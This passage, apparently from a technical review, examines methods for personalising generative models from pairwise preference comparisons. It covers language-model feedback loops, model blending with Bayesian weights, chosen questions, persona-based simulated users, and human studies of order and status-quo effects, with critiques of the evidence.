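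Knowing the criteria was therefore usually not enough to satisfy the judge in one attempt. But direct prompting produced a single design, while Feedback Descent had five rounds, so extra attempts may explain part of the difference. The judge was also an AI applying a written description of each style, and people might have chosen differently.

**Prompts.** Here the method improved instructions for other language models on four tasks. The main rival was GEPA, which also uses a language model to revise prompts in the light of their mistakes, but was designed specifically for this purpose. The scores on held-out test examples were:

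| Task | Qwen3-8B, Feedback Descent | Qwen3-8B, GEPA | GPT-4.1 mini, Feedback Descent | GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from several documents (HotpotQA) | 60.00 | 62.33 | 68.33 | 69.00 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 38.78 | 38.61 | 54.59 | 52.72 |
| Checking claims (HoVer) | 60.00 | 52.33 | 57.67 | 51.67 |
| Protecting private information (PUPA) | 90.90 | 91.85 | 85.66 | 94.47 |

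Each method won four of the eight comparisons. Feedback Descent's clearest wins were on checking claims, and its worst loss was on privacy with GPT-4.1 mini.

The system used more information than comparisons alone provide. It scored every prompt on validation examples and kept the most accurate one, so it had a numerical measure of what it was trying to improve. The explanations came from an automatic analysis of which examples each prompt got right. A person choosing between two drafts doesn't provide a score or an analysis of this kind.

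**Molecules.** In the third test, the system designed molecules that should bind to one of six proteins and also resemble usable drugs. A simulation gave each molecule a score, with higher scores being better. Lee and colleagues also ran versions with less feedback:

| Method | Average score over six proteins |
|---|---|
| Feedback Descent | 9.91 |
| Gaussian process with numerical scores | 9.46 |
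| Feedback Descent, told only whether the latest molecule was better | 8.17 |
| Independent attempts without feedback | 8.13 |
| Feedback Descent, with explanations attached to the wrong molecules | 7.81 |

Yes-or-no answers were hardly more useful than no feedback, and misplaced explanations were worse than none, so the content of the feedback clearly mattered. But the full feedback included chemical measurements, details of the simulated binding and comparisons with known compounds, which is far more than a reason for preferring one molecule to another. The average also combines very different results for different proteins. One protein accounted for nearly half of the total gap between full and yes-or-no feedback, with scores of 10.62 and 5.86. On another, the scores were 9.80 and 9.44.

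The molecule test also differed from the loop by generating molecules in batches of eight and selecting the ten best as examples, instead of keeping a single current best.

### Is one bit per comparison too little?

Lee and colleagues argue that it is, when the space of possible outputs is large. Their mathematical case compares a search that receives directions with one that does not. Suppose each explanation points, on average, in the direction in which utility rises fastest. Under certain conditions on the shape of the utility, the expected gap to the best output after each round is at most

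1 − μα²/(L(α² + σ²))

times the gap before it. Here α measures how strongly the feedback follows the slope, σ measures its noise, L limits how fast the slope can change, and μ measures how steep the utility must be wherever it is below its maximum. If L is ten times μ and α equals σ, the gap shrinks by at least 5% per round and halves in about 14 rounds. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula.

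One way to search without directions is to try points at random. If utility has a single smooth peak in d dimensions, the expected difference in utility between the peak and the best of N random points shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−2/d). Halving that difference takes about 6 times as many tries in 5 dimensions, 1,000 times as many in 20, and 4 billion times as many in 64.

The exponential bounds cover only random sampling and testing every point on a grid, neither of which uses earlier answers to choose the next candidate, so they don't show that comparisons themselves are too weak. A method that does use earlier answers can need far fewer comparisons. For a utility with a single peak, Yue and Joachims proved a bound for yes-or-no answers in which the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of settings rather than exponentially, though it is still impractical for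 one user.

The advantage of explanations also depends on how much each one covers. Lee and colleagues show that if each piece of feedback reveals the slope along only one randomly chosen dimension, the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. Much ordinary criticism also covers only one aspect at a time. For example, advice to add a shadow doesn't help with the unicorn's legs. But a good critic doesn't pick faults at random, and will usually mention the most serious one first.

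Another reply is that a system with good features doesn't have to search the whole space. If it needs to tell apart ten levels of each weight, five features give 100,000 combinations, which require at least 17 yes-or-no answers to distinguish. A 64-number embedding requires at least 213. The actual numbers are higher because users make mistakes and questions rarely split the possibilities evenly. But the calculation shows that the number of things the system has to learn about the user matters more than the number of texts it could write.

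Information from other sources can also replace some of the user's answers. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* tested this on the driving style of a simulated car with five settings. One version ran 100 numerical evaluations, using a rough model of how people drive, before asking a simulated passenger to compare journeys. A version that learned only from comparisons needed 10 to 15 of them to reach the level at which the first version began its comparisons. Each comparison took two journeys, so the numerical data saved the passenger 20 to 30 journeys. That saving was an average over only five trials, and it depended on the passenger's taste being similar to that of other drivers.

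The molecule test does not show whether a utility model would make better use of yes-or-no answers than a language model. With yes-or-no feedback, the language model had to work out what the answers implied without a posterior or a fitted surface. The Gaussian process did much better, but it received numerical scores. A direct test would give a utility model and a language model the same yes-or-no answers.

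The argument is strongest when a feature is missing, because the user can name it in one sentence. *Coactive Critiquing* turns such explanations into features, which keeps their benefit and still lets the system estimate how much each property matters.

### Choosing a model

A weighted sum is the better choice when good features are available and the user will answer only a few questions. It is also the best of these options when the system will reuse what it learns, because the weights apply to any candidate whose features the system can measure. A surface fitted over one task's settings does not carry over to another task.

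A Gaussian process or GLISp suits a small number of adjustable settings, such as the sliders of an image editor or the controls of a machine, where the ideal probably lies somewhere in the middle and the user needs one good result. The successful tests with up to eight settings used dozens of comparisons, and sometimes more than a hundred. The Gaussian process is safer than GLISp if the user makes mistakes, because it models them explicitly. With dozens of settings and no good features, local search is more promising, provided there is a decent starting point and something other than a person can make most of the comparisons.

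Feedback Descent works well for text and code when the judge can explain what is wrong. An AI judge can do this easily, but many of the people preference learning is meant for cannot explain their choices. Without a utility model, the system also cannot estimate how likely a challenger is to win, and one mistaken verdict can cause a worse candidate to replace a good current best. The double judging in the drawing test reduces this risk when the judge is a program, but a person would find it tedious to answer every question twice.

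A system can also start with a simple model and correct it. In the driving study, the more consistent of the two combined models started with the estimate from the numerical data and added a Gaussian process to model how the passenger's preferences differed from it. The other model had to learn how closely the two sources were related, which is hard with little data. A weighted sum would also work as the starting estimate. Early answers would then affect the estimate for every candidate, as they do with linear weights, and later answers could correct it wherever it did not fit the user's choices.

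## Experiments on language model outputs with simulated users

Researchers who personalise language models often use another language model in place of the user. They give it a description of a person, called a *persona*, and ask it to compare outputs as that person would. The learning system receives the answers but not the description. It estimates the persona's weights and produces personalised outputs for new requests. The model playing the persona then judges whether these outputs are better than ordinary ones.

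Two of the personas in Shen and colleagues' experiments read summaries of chest X-ray reports. The ward clinician wants every new finding and the position of every medical device, and considers missing information worse than extra length. The emergency doctor wants the most urgent conclusion first and, if both summaries state it, prefers the shorter one. Neither description contains weights.

### What a persona tests

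In most simulations with a known utility, the experimenter builds the user's preferences from quantities the system can measure. A persona's preferences instead come from a language model's reading of a description, so the system's features may miss something the persona cares about. For example, one of Shen and colleagues' personas prefers stories in which a wrongdoer makes amends to stories that end in punishment, but none of their 16 story features measures this.

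These experiments also test whether the system can use its estimated weights to produce better outputs. Many simulations with a known utility do not test this, because the system only has to pick from a list.

The drawback of simulating users with personas is that researchers can't calculate regret, because a persona has no explicit utility function. They report win rates instead. A win rate shows how often one output beats another, but not by how much or how far the winner is from the best possible output.

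### Order effects

Language models that compare two outputs often favour one position. Shen and colleagues therefore showed the persona every pair twice, once in each order, and used an answer only if the two verdicts agreed. In their final tests, the verdict changed with the order for between 16.5% and 36.3% of the inputs.

Position bias could do particular harm when each new candidate is compared with the current best. If the system always shows the current best first, a user who favours the first position will keep it too often, and each of those answers will update the posterior over the weights as if it reflected the user's preferences. Showing the two candidates in random order turns the bias into ordinary noise.

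Discarding inconsistent answers makes a simulated user easier to learn from than a real one. Shen and colleagues' budget of 100 answers counts only those that passed the filter. If 60% of pairs passed, 100 answers would take about 167 pairs, or 333 verdicts at two per pair. The filter also probably removes many close comparisons.

### One model as teacher and examiner

If the same language model supplies the answers and judges the results, its biases can affect both. For example, if it favors long texts whatever the persona, a system that learns to write long texts will score well without having learned anything about the persona.

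When Shen and colleagues repeated the X-ray comparisons about thirteen hours later, at least 99.6% of the judge's clear verdicts were the same. The judge is therefore consistent, but it could still be biased. When they replaced the judge of image captions with GPT-5-mini, the win rate of the personalised outputs over the standard alternative fell from 79.8% to 74.7%, so most of the advantage remained.

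Comparisons between two good methods depended more on the judge. One comparison was with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a separate model on each persona's answers. On X-ray summaries, Shen and colleagues' method beat DPO in 55.4% of clear verdicts with the original judge and 83.3% with another.

The wording of the persona mattered too. Shen and colleagues chose six pairs of personas with contrasting tastes and checked that each persona preferred the model fitted to its own answers. This still held for five of the six pairs after they paraphrased the descriptions. In the sixth, rewording the ward clinician's description raised the share of verdicts that depended on the order of the options from 49.4% to 73.4%. The reworded clinician chose the model fitted to the original clinician in only 34.5% of the 119 clear verdicts.

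### Do personas answer like real people?

The most direct evidence comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had given their preferences for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each person talked to four language models without knowing which was which, then rated and ranked them. GPT-4o simulated each participant in the same experiment, using that person's profile.

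The simulated participants ranked the four models in broadly the same order as the real ones, but they predicted individual judgements far less accurately than people's own consistency would allow. Compared with the real participants, they were also much more alike, talked about different topics and showed stronger position biases. Simulated users may therefore be good enough for ranking methods on average, but they are much less reliable as stand-ins for a particular person, which personalisation requires.

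More information about a person does not necessarily enable a language model to predict their preferences. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four models could predict which parts of a personalised research report its reader had disliked. The models received material about the reader and six examples, but did no better than always guessing the more common answer.

Extra detail in a persona can distort its preferences. In *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated user of a recommender system some tastes and a separate trait for how long the user kept browsing. Users with a stronger browsing trait engaged with items that did not match their tastes, but their satisfaction scores still rose.

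Simulated users can also make a system look better or worse than it is, depending on the task. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), AI agents completed 45.2% of tasks with real users in the United States. With simulated users, the agents succeeded less often on the hardest tasks and more often on moderately difficult ones. Users in this study worked through tasks with an agent and did not compare outputs, so the result is only indirect evidence about preference learning.

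### Blending specialised models

Shen and colleagues call their method Bayesian Pairwise Merging (BPM). They tested it on X-ray summaries, image captions and short stories, with six or seven personas per task. It works as follows:

1. **Train one specialised model per feature.** Each starts from the same base model and learns to score highly on a single measure, such as clinical accuracy, readability or vivid imagery. There were 29 models for X-ray summaries, 21 for captions and 16 for stories.
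2. **Collect comparisons.** The specialised models, an equal blend of them and 20 random blends all respond to the same 250 inputs. The system draws four pairs of responses per input, and the persona compares them.
3. **Compute a posterior over the weights.** The prior treats all features alike, and no weight can be negative.
4. **Blend the models.** The average weights under the posterior become the proportions of the blend. If the average weight on imagery is 0.12, the imagery model contributes 12% to the average of the models' parameters.

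Before the first answer, the average weights are all equal, so the method returns the equal blend. Beating that blend therefore shows that the answers helped. The table gives BPM's win rate against the equal blend, first counting only clear verdicts, then also counting ties and order-dependent verdicts as half a win each.

| Task | 100 answers, clear verdicts | 100 answers, all verdicts | 500 answers, clear verdicts | 500 answers, all verdicts |
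|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray summaries | 91.7% | 76.5% | 88.4% | 74.0% |
| Image captions | 77.1% | 71.9% | 78.7% | 73.9% |
| Stories | 64.3% | 58.6% | 76.1% | 66.4% |

The advantage is smaller, but remains, when comparisons without a clear winner are included. For stories after 100 answers, the two columns imply that the personalised version won about 39% of all comparisons and lost about 21%, with no clear winner in the rest. Shen and colleagues also found an improvement over the equal blend on all three tasks after only 10 answers.

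Length and reading difficulty do not explain all of these preferences. One pair of personas was a children's librarian and the fiction editor of a literary magazine. When they compared stories of similar length and reading level, the librarian preferred the model fitted to the librarian's answers in all 33 clear verdicts, while the editor preferred that model in only 3 of 34.

Shen and colleagues drew all the pairs before they computed any posterior, and every persona judged the same pool. The results are therefore evidence that a posterior over weights can improve generated text and captions, but not evidence for or against choosing informative challengers or keeping a current best.

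### A check with one person

One of the researchers repeated the caption experiment by hand, playing two personas. The first chose captions for a picture book for young children, and the second edited a photography magazine. The researcher gave 100 clear answers as the first persona and 89 as the second, then judged the resulting models on new images without knowing which model had written which caption.

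| Persona | Model fitted to this persona, compared with | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture book | Equal blend | 44 | 8 | 48 |
| Magazine editor | Equal blend | 84 | 7 | 9 |
| Picture book | Magazine editor's model | 89 | 5 | 6 |
| Magazine editor | Picture-book model | 93 | 3 | 4 |

A human can therefore supply the comparisons, and the method responds to them. However, this person was following written instructions and knew what the researchers hoped to find. The language model had also given a clear verdict on every pair beforehand. A user choosing between more similar captions according to their own taste would be a harder test.

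### Rivals that the personas preferred

Several other methods used the same answers. The next table shows how often BPM beat each of them after 100 and 500 answers, counting only clear verdicts. A figure below 50% means the personas preferred the other method more often.

| Rival | X-ray summaries | Image captions | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 28.4%, 43.9% | 44.7%, 45.4% | 43.4%, 46.3% |
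| Weights that can be negative | 24.3%, 50.2% | 15.6%, 19.2% | 33.2%, 33.7% |
| DPO | 37.9%, 57.6% | 7.9%, 16.0% | 36.1%, 49.0% |
| Written principles | 74.4%, 88.6% | 48.2%, 59.5% | 44.0%, 52.6% |
| Weights guessed from the description | 59.6%, 81.9% | 72.0%, 76.2% | 58.9%, 72.4% |
| Penalised logistic regression | 74.9%, 84.1% | 72.1%, 75.3% | 57.3%, 71.5% |

*Maximum likelihood* uses the weights that make the answers most probable and ignores the prior. The personas preferred its outputs on all three tasks, by a wide margin for X-ray summaries after 100 answers. The posterior mean therefore did not produce the best outputs, even though it minimizes the expected squared error in the weights.

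One likely reason is that the average weights stay too close to equal when there are few answers. Shen and colleagues tested a compromise that moved the maximum likelihood weights partway back towards equal. After 100 answers, the compromise still beat BPM on X-ray summaries, winning 69.8% of clear verdicts. On captions and stories, where it moved the weights further back, it won only 41.9% and 44.5%. Weights further from equal therefore seem to have helped on all three tasks.

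Another reason is that even the right weights may not be the right proportions for a blend. Shen and colleagues used the estimated weights to score the caption models, and in 125 of 126 cases a single specialised model had a higher estimated utility than the blend. But choosing the model with the highest estimated utility worked badly on X-ray summaries, where after 100 answers the selected model's win rate against the equal blend was 53.5 percentage points lower than BPM's. This may be because a model trained on one score can raise it in ways that no reader wants.

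Allowing negative weights helped most with captions, perhaps because the blend could then move away from a property the persona disliked, such as long words. DPO also did very well on captions, but it requires training a new model for every user. BPM only computes a posterior and averages existing models.

The methods in the last three rows show that BPM was not a weak competitor. In the first, a language model read the persona's answers and wrote principles for the equal blend to follow. BPM clearly beat this method on X-ray summaries, but did slightly worse on captions and stories after 100 answers. On every task, BPM beat the weights that a language model guessed from the persona's description. For these personas, 100 choices therefore gave better weights than a written description did, at least when a language model had to turn the description into numbers.

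BPM's weights were more stable than those of maximum likelihood. Shen and colleagues fitted each method to three different samples of 100 answers and added up the absolute differences between the resulting weights, which can total at most 2. The average was between 0.31 and 0.47 for BPM and between 0.81 and 0.98 for maximum likelihood. Stability is useful if someone wants to interpret the weights, but it doesn't show that the weights are accurate, because a method that ignored the answers and always returned equal weights would be perfectly stable.

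### How much the posterior had learned

To test whether the posterior's uncertainty is accurate, Shen and colleagues simulated users with known weights and a known temperature, all drawn from the system's prior. The system then calculated a 90% interval for each weight divided by the temperature.

| Source of the interval | Contained the true value, 10 answers | Contained the true value, 25 answers | Average width, 10 answers | Average width, 25 answers |
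|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 88.9% | 89.2% | 0.176 | 0.191 |
| Prior alone | 89.8% | 89.9% | 0.171 | 0.171 |
| Maximum likelihood with resampling | 53.1% | 61.6% | 11.144 | 8.974 |

The posterior intervals were far better than those from maximum likelihood, but no better than those from the prior alone. The experimenters drew the true values from the prior, so 90% intervals from the prior should contain about 90% of them without using any answers. Correct posterior intervals should do the same on average, so the test mainly confirms that the calculation works. If the system had learned much about the size of each weight from the answers, the posterior intervals would have been narrower than the prior intervals, but they were slightly wider.

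The answers could still move the average weights in a useful direction, which is consistent with the better outputs after 10 answers.

A poor prior can make the intervals unreliable. When Shen and colleagues made the system's prior twice as concentrated around equal weights as the true distribution, the 90% intervals for the weights themselves contained the true values only 71% to 77% of the time, even with up to 100 answers. A system that chooses challengers by their expected utility of selection would use the same posterior, so a poor prior could lead it to ask the wrong questions early on.

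### Spectral Souping: adapting as answers arrive

Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Souping*, also combine specialised models. Their main version combines the models' outputs instead of their parameters. Before a language model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it gives every possible token a score. The combined score is

(1 − λ₁ − … − λ_K) × base model's score + λ₁ × model 1's score + … + λ_K × model K's score

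The system learns a user's weights, λ₁ to λ_K, from the user's comparisons. A negative weight steers the text away from what the corresponding model would write.

An appendix describes how to keep a Gaussian posterior over these weights and update it after every answer. Let Δ list the differences between the winner's and the loser's scores from each specialised model, and let p be the probability the system had given to the observed answer. If λ̄ is the list of average weights and S is the covariance matrix, which records the uncertainty, the update is

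S_new⁻¹ = S⁻¹ + p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ

λ̄_new = λ̄ + (1 − p)S_newΔ

The first line reduces uncertainty in the direction of Δ, most of all when both answers were about equally likely. The second line moves the weights towards the winner, and moves them further if the answer was unexpected.

For a single weight with mean 0 and variance 1, and a difference of 2, the system gives either answer a probability of one half, so after the first answer the variance falls to 0.5 and the mean rises to 0.5. The mean rises to 0.69 if the user gives the same answer again, but falls to −0.02 if they give the opposite answer, so the two answers nearly cancel out. Each update takes little computation, which avoids the delays of sampling.

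The experiments compared Spectral Souping with a model trained by reinforcement learning for each test user, which served as a practical upper limit.

| Task | Specialised models | Simulated test users | Share of the tailored model's performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset | 30 | Publicly available reward models | 83% |
| Writing prompts for an image generator over five turns | 32 | Scoring functions trained on whole sessions | 88% |
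| Sleep coaching | 15 | Gemini 1.5 Flash with different scoring rubrics | 72% |

The test users were new to the system, so it could not succeed by memorising their tastes. There were five for each task, although the appendix gives eight for UltraFeedback. Only the sleep-coaching task used a language model as the judge. In the other tasks, a fixed function scored every output, so those test users were closer to the simulations with a known utility.

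Spectral Souping also did better than three other ways of combining models, including Personalized Soups, which averages the parameters of specialised models. It beat Personalized Soups even after Chow and colleagues had tuned that method's weights. However, the percentages in the table depend on where each reward scale has its zero. Without the score of an unpersonalised model, they do not show how much of the possible improvement the method achieved.

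Performance fell sharply when the system had fewer than about 7 specialised models for UltraFeedback, 5 for image prompts and 13 for sleep coaching. A user's answers can help only if some combination of the available models produces what that user wants.

Chow and colleagues describe fitting the weights by logistic regression in their main experiments, and do not attribute any result to the Gaussian update. Their results are therefore evidence for combining models as answers arrive, but not for the posterior. Shen and colleagues adapted the regression to their own fixed set of answers. This produced the rival method that has negative weights in the earlier table. The personas preferred the rival's outputs to BPM's in 14 of 15 combinations of task and number of answers. Using the same way of blending for both methods made little difference, so the advantage came mainly from the estimated weights.

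In the UltraFeedback test, Chow and colleagues took pairs from an existing dataset and kept those on which preferences conflicted. These pairs are informative about differences between users, but Chow and colleagues did not choose them to resolve uncertainty about a particular user. In the other two tasks, the outputs came from interactive sessions, but no rule selected comparisons for how informative they would be or paired a new candidate with an earlier winner. The method is "online" in the sense that its weights change during use, so its results cannot show whether the current best is a good choice to compare new candidates with.

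### Choosing the questions before the first answer

Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, chose comparisons for how much they would reveal about the user's preferences. Their system, first released in December 2025, learns which style of image a user likes. In each of six steps, it adds a phrase, such as a style or a type of lighting, to each of four prompts. The user then sees an image for each partial prompt and picks the best. The features are 768 numbers from CLIP, a network that gives related texts and images similar embeddings.

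Before the user answers anything, the system plans sets of prompts that should reveal as much as possible about the weights. It measures this with the *Fisher information*, which is larger when the answers would pin down the weights more precisely. If the user is equally likely to choose any of K options, one choice provides

(1/K)(φ₁φ₁ᵀ + … + φ_Kφ_Kᵀ) − μμᵀ

where φ₁ to φ_K are the options' features and μ is their average. This measures how much the options differ in each direction. With two options, the formula becomes ΔΔᵀ/4, which is what the Gaussian update in Spectral Souping adds when p is one half.

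The true choice probabilities depend on the unknown weights, so Schacht and colleagues assume equal probabilities. This lets them plan the questions in advance, which took about ten minutes for a vocabulary of about 5,000 phrases. They also describe a version that revises the plan after each batch of answers.

In tests with three known sets of weights, the planned questions recovered the weights more accurately than random questions did. Schacht and colleagues then used GPT-4.1-mini as the user and instructed it to prefer one of ten styles. After 50 rounds of six choices, they measured how often the estimated weights predicted the model's choice among four new images, where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

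| Style | Planned questions | Random questions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberpunk | 81.1% | 52.8% | +28.3 |
| Ancient | 71.7% | 48.9% | +22.8 |
| Watercolour | 61.7% | 39.4% | +22.2 |
| Futuristic | 77.2% | 57.2% | +20.0 |
| Medieval | 66.7% | 50.6% | +16.1 |
| Sunny | 48.9% | 35.0% | +13.9 |
| Minimalist | 53.9% | 45.6% | +8.3 |
| Noir | 47.2% | 51.7% | −4.4 |
| Landscape | 51.1% | 61.7% | −10.6 |
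| Forest | 45.0% | 67.8% | −22.8 |
| Average | 60.4% | 51.1% | +9.4 |

Planning does better on average, but the difference varies widely between styles. If the styles were a random sample of possible tastes, a 95% interval for the average difference would run from about −3 to +21 points. The test questions also seem to have come from the same rounds as each method's training questions. Planned questions contain more varied images, so their answers may be easier to predict. The tests with known weights avoid this problem, because both methods had to predict preferences between prompts built from phrases kept out of training.

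With planned questions, accuracy stayed near 60% whether the system had learned from 10 rounds or 50, perhaps because the features did not capture what the language model was judging or because its choices were inconsistent.

Schacht and colleagues also show images from a preliminary trial with one person, who liked green, natural scenes. They present the highest-ranked images from both methods but no score from the participant. The trial illustrates how the system is used, but it cannot show why planning did worst on the forest style in the simulated test.

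The planned questions are designed only to estimate the weights accurately, so the user may not want any of the images shown. The study supports choosing questions for the information they provide rather than at random, but it did not test keeping the user's favourite image as an option in the next question.

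## Experiments with people

A persona's tastes come from a written description, but real people may not know what they want until they see it. Pădurean and colleagues tested both situations with 960 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each participant had one request, for either a meal suggestion or a picture of a video-game character. Half played an assigned persona, and the other half followed their own tastes.

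For half the participants, UserAlign chose the comparisons by pairing the model's current best candidate with its strongest plausible rival. The others compared random pairs. Participants answered 10 questions about a list of 20 meals or 20 questions about a set of 40 images. Each method then picked the candidate with the highest estimated utility, and the participant compared it with the generator's default output. The table shows how often the chosen candidate won, with standard errors in brackets. Each figure in the UserAlign and random-pairs columns comes from about 120 people.

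| Task and taste | Questions | UserAlign | Random pairs | Random candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meals, assigned persona | 5 | 82.5% (3.5) | 71.7% (4.1) | 44.2% (3.2) |
| Meals, assigned persona | 10 | 89.2% (2.8) | 78.3% (3.8) | 44.2% (3.2) |
| Meals, own taste | 5 | 79.2% (3.7) | 73.3% (4.0) | 43.8% (3.2) |
| Meals, own taste | 10 | 85.8% (3.2) | 76.7% (3.9) | 43.8% (3.2) |
| Images, assigned persona | 10 | 81.7% (3.5) | 75.6% (3.9) | 46.9% (3.2) |
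| Images, assigned persona | 20 | 90.0% (2.7) | 81.5% (3.6) | 46.9% (3.2) |
| Images, own taste | 10 | 79.8% (3.7) | 78.3% (3.8) | 42.3% (3.2) |
| Images, own taste | 20 | 82.4% (3.5) | 79.2% (3.7) | 42.3% (3.2) |

Asking for comparisons helped much more than choosing them well. For meals with an assigned persona, ten random comparisons raised the win rate from 44% to 78%, and choosing the comparisons added another 11 points.

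At the end of the sessions, UserAlign's average lead over random pairs was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 13. Among people who followed their own tastes, the average lead was 6.2 points, with an interval from about −1 to 13. For images, this group's result was 82.4% against 79.2% for random pairs, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence that choosing the questions helps is therefore weakest for people following their own tastes, who are the people the method is meant to help.

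In simulated runs on four tasks, GPT-4o-mini played the personas. UserAlign's strictest setting took 19 to 49 questions on average, and its output beat the default 95% to 100% of the time. Choosing pairs at random never exceeded 94%, even with 199 questions. With 1,000 meal suggestions instead of 20, UserAlign reached 97% after 20 questions, compared with 83% for random pairs.

Pădurean and colleagues did not test the simplest alternative, comparing the last winner with a random new candidate without learning any weights. After ten correct answers, the user would have seen 11 of the 20 meals, and the best of those 11 would have an average rank of 1.75 on the full list. It is therefore unclear how much the learned weights help with a list this short. They should matter more with 1,000 candidates.

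### Using the answers for new prompts

Each participant in the UserAlign experiment had only one request, so the experiment didn't test whether weights learned for one request work for another. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with PReF, which learns a few features from many users and then estimates a new user's weights. Their 28 volunteers were all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT.

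Each volunteer compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. PReF chose the first 15 comparisons and used them to learn the volunteer's weights. The last 15 were a test, though the volunteers did not know this. In the test, one answer was GPT-4o's default response, limited to one paragraph, and the other was a personalised revision of it. The researchers couldn't retrain GPT-4o, so they had it write many revisions in different styles, such as formal or humorous, and selected the one with the highest estimated utility.

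The personalised answers had a win rate of 67%, with a 95% interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. Volunteers could choose neither answer, which counted as a tie. The interval is about twice as wide as it would be for 420 independent answers, which fits the large differences between volunteers. Some preferred the personalised answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that their features, which came from simulated users with a small set of attributes, may have missed what the indifferent volunteers cared about.

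The study is evidence that 15 answers from a user can improve responses to prompts the user has not seen. But only the personalised response was a revision, so part of the gain may have come from revision itself or from a taste that most volunteers shared. Showing each volunteer some revisions selected for someone else would have separated these effects from personalisation. The study also did not test random questions with volunteers, although in simulations 15 chosen questions had worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

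### Earlier tests with robots

A yes-or-no answer does not show how strongly the user prefers one option. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) tested a slider that lets people indicate the strength of their preference. Participants watched pairs of videos of a robot serving a drink and trained it to match their preferences, such as which drink it served and how fast it moved. The alternative to the slider was a choice between the first video, the second and "About Equal". The first experiment had 18 participants and the second had 14, and each person answered 10 questions per method.

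Weights learned from the slider predicted people's later answers better than weights learned from the simpler choice, whether the system chose questions at random or for the information they would provide. In the main analysis, those later answers also came from the slider, which may have favoured that method. People did not rate the robot's final behaviour significantly higher after using the slider, and they found the simpler choice easier.

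Better weights may have made little difference because the task was easy. In a driving simulation with chosen questions, the slider raised the cosine similarity between the estimated and true weights from 0.77 to 0.86 after 20 questions, but the simpler choice already produced behaviour with 97% of the best possible utility.

The first experiment also compared informative questions with random ones, using the slider for both. The informative questions led to better predictions and slightly higher ratings of the robot's behaviour (p ≈ 0.05). This is some evidence that choosing informative questions helps with real users, though the experiment had only 18 participants.

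In 2013, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag reported five training runs in *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, in which the experimenters taught a small wheeled robot called an e-puck. Every comparison included the current best, and they tested no other way of choosing the pairs. Their experience with robots had already convinced them that APRIL's assumption of error-free answers was unrealistic, so they added a model of mistakes.

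### When people favour the current best

The usual response models assume that the user's answer depends on the margin and not on which candidate won earlier. *Reducing Choice Overload without Reducing Choices* (Besedeš, Deck and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people treat an earlier winner differently. In the experiment, 111 people chose among 16 gambles that each paid either $25 or nothing. The best gamble was the one most likely to pay, so the researchers could identify it without knowing anyone's tastes.

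Every participant used three procedures. In one, they saw all 16 gambles at once. In another, they chose from four gambles, then compared their choice with three new ones, and repeated this until they had seen all 16. In the third, they picked a winner from each of four separate groups and then chose among the four winners.

| Procedure | Chose the best gamble | Average loss in the chance of payment | Average time |
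|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 23% | 14 points | 89 seconds |
| Keep the winner in each round | 25% | 14 points | 124 seconds |
| Send the winners to a final | 36% | 12 points | 142 seconds |

Keeping the winner gave no significant improvement over showing everything at once. Besedeš and colleagues estimate that people found a gamble that had won the previous round about as attractive as a new one with a chance of paying about 10 percentage points higher, such as 80% instead of 70%. If their fitted model also holds for pairs, people would choose the earlier winner over an equally good newcomer about 61% of the time.

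Besedeš and colleagues attribute this to status quo bias, though some people may simply have misjudged the same gamble again. In the loop, either cause would distort the posterior by letting the current best win comparisons it should lose.

Removing this bias may not account for all of the final's advantage. When each round's winner stays in, the best gamble may have to win five rounds, but in the tournament it only has to win two. If mistakes in different rounds were independent, this difference alone would produce success rates of about 16% when the winner stays in and 23% in the tournament.

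Besedeš and colleagues' remedy is the tournament's final round. A preference-learning system could do the same by saving each candidate that has been the current best and asking the user to choose among them at the end. But people may not like this. Half of the participants ranked the tournament as their least favourite procedure, and of the 30 who did best with it, only 17% preferred it.

A system could also include the bias in its response model. With the logistic model, the probability that the challenger wins would become

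1/(1 + e^(−(z − b)/T))

where z is the margin, T is the temperature and b is the advantage of being the current best. The system would have to learn b from the same few answers as the weights. Occasionally comparing two new candidates would help, because neither would have this advantage.

### Memory and order

A robot has to finish one demonstration before it starts the next, so the user compares the new one with a memory of an earlier one. *Order matters* (Hu, Domenech and Pessiglione, 2020) reports three experiments on this kind of choice, with 92 people in total. Participants rated items such as snacks, films and music albums. They then viewed three to six of them one at a time and picked their favourite.

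People were more likely to choose the item they had rated highest if it appeared early in the sequence. In the model that best explained this, people silently compare each new item with the best so far, then value the winner more and the loser less. An item that appears early can win more of these comparisons.

The model worked best when participants could not look at earlier items again, or needed extra time to do so. When all the items were visible at the end, it no longer had this advantage. This supports showing the current best and the challenger side by side. For a robot, the system could replay a recording of the current best.

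Studies of tasting also find order effects, but in different directions. In *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues gave people two to five wines and found a large advantage for the first. With two wines, people chose the first about 70% of the time. With four or five, the last wine also had an advantage. Pacific Standard's *First and Last Competitors Have the Edge* reports that this second advantage appeared only among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about wine.

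The researchers think these tasters kept comparing each new wine with their current favourite. In a passage quoted on MindBlog (2009), they give an example in which each new wine has a 30% chance of beating the favourite. With five wines, the first would win all four comparisons 24% of the time, and the last would be the final choice 30% of the time. The second, third and fourth would be chosen 10%, 15% and 21% of the time. A current best can therefore be favoured in every comparison and still be likely to lose its place during a long session.

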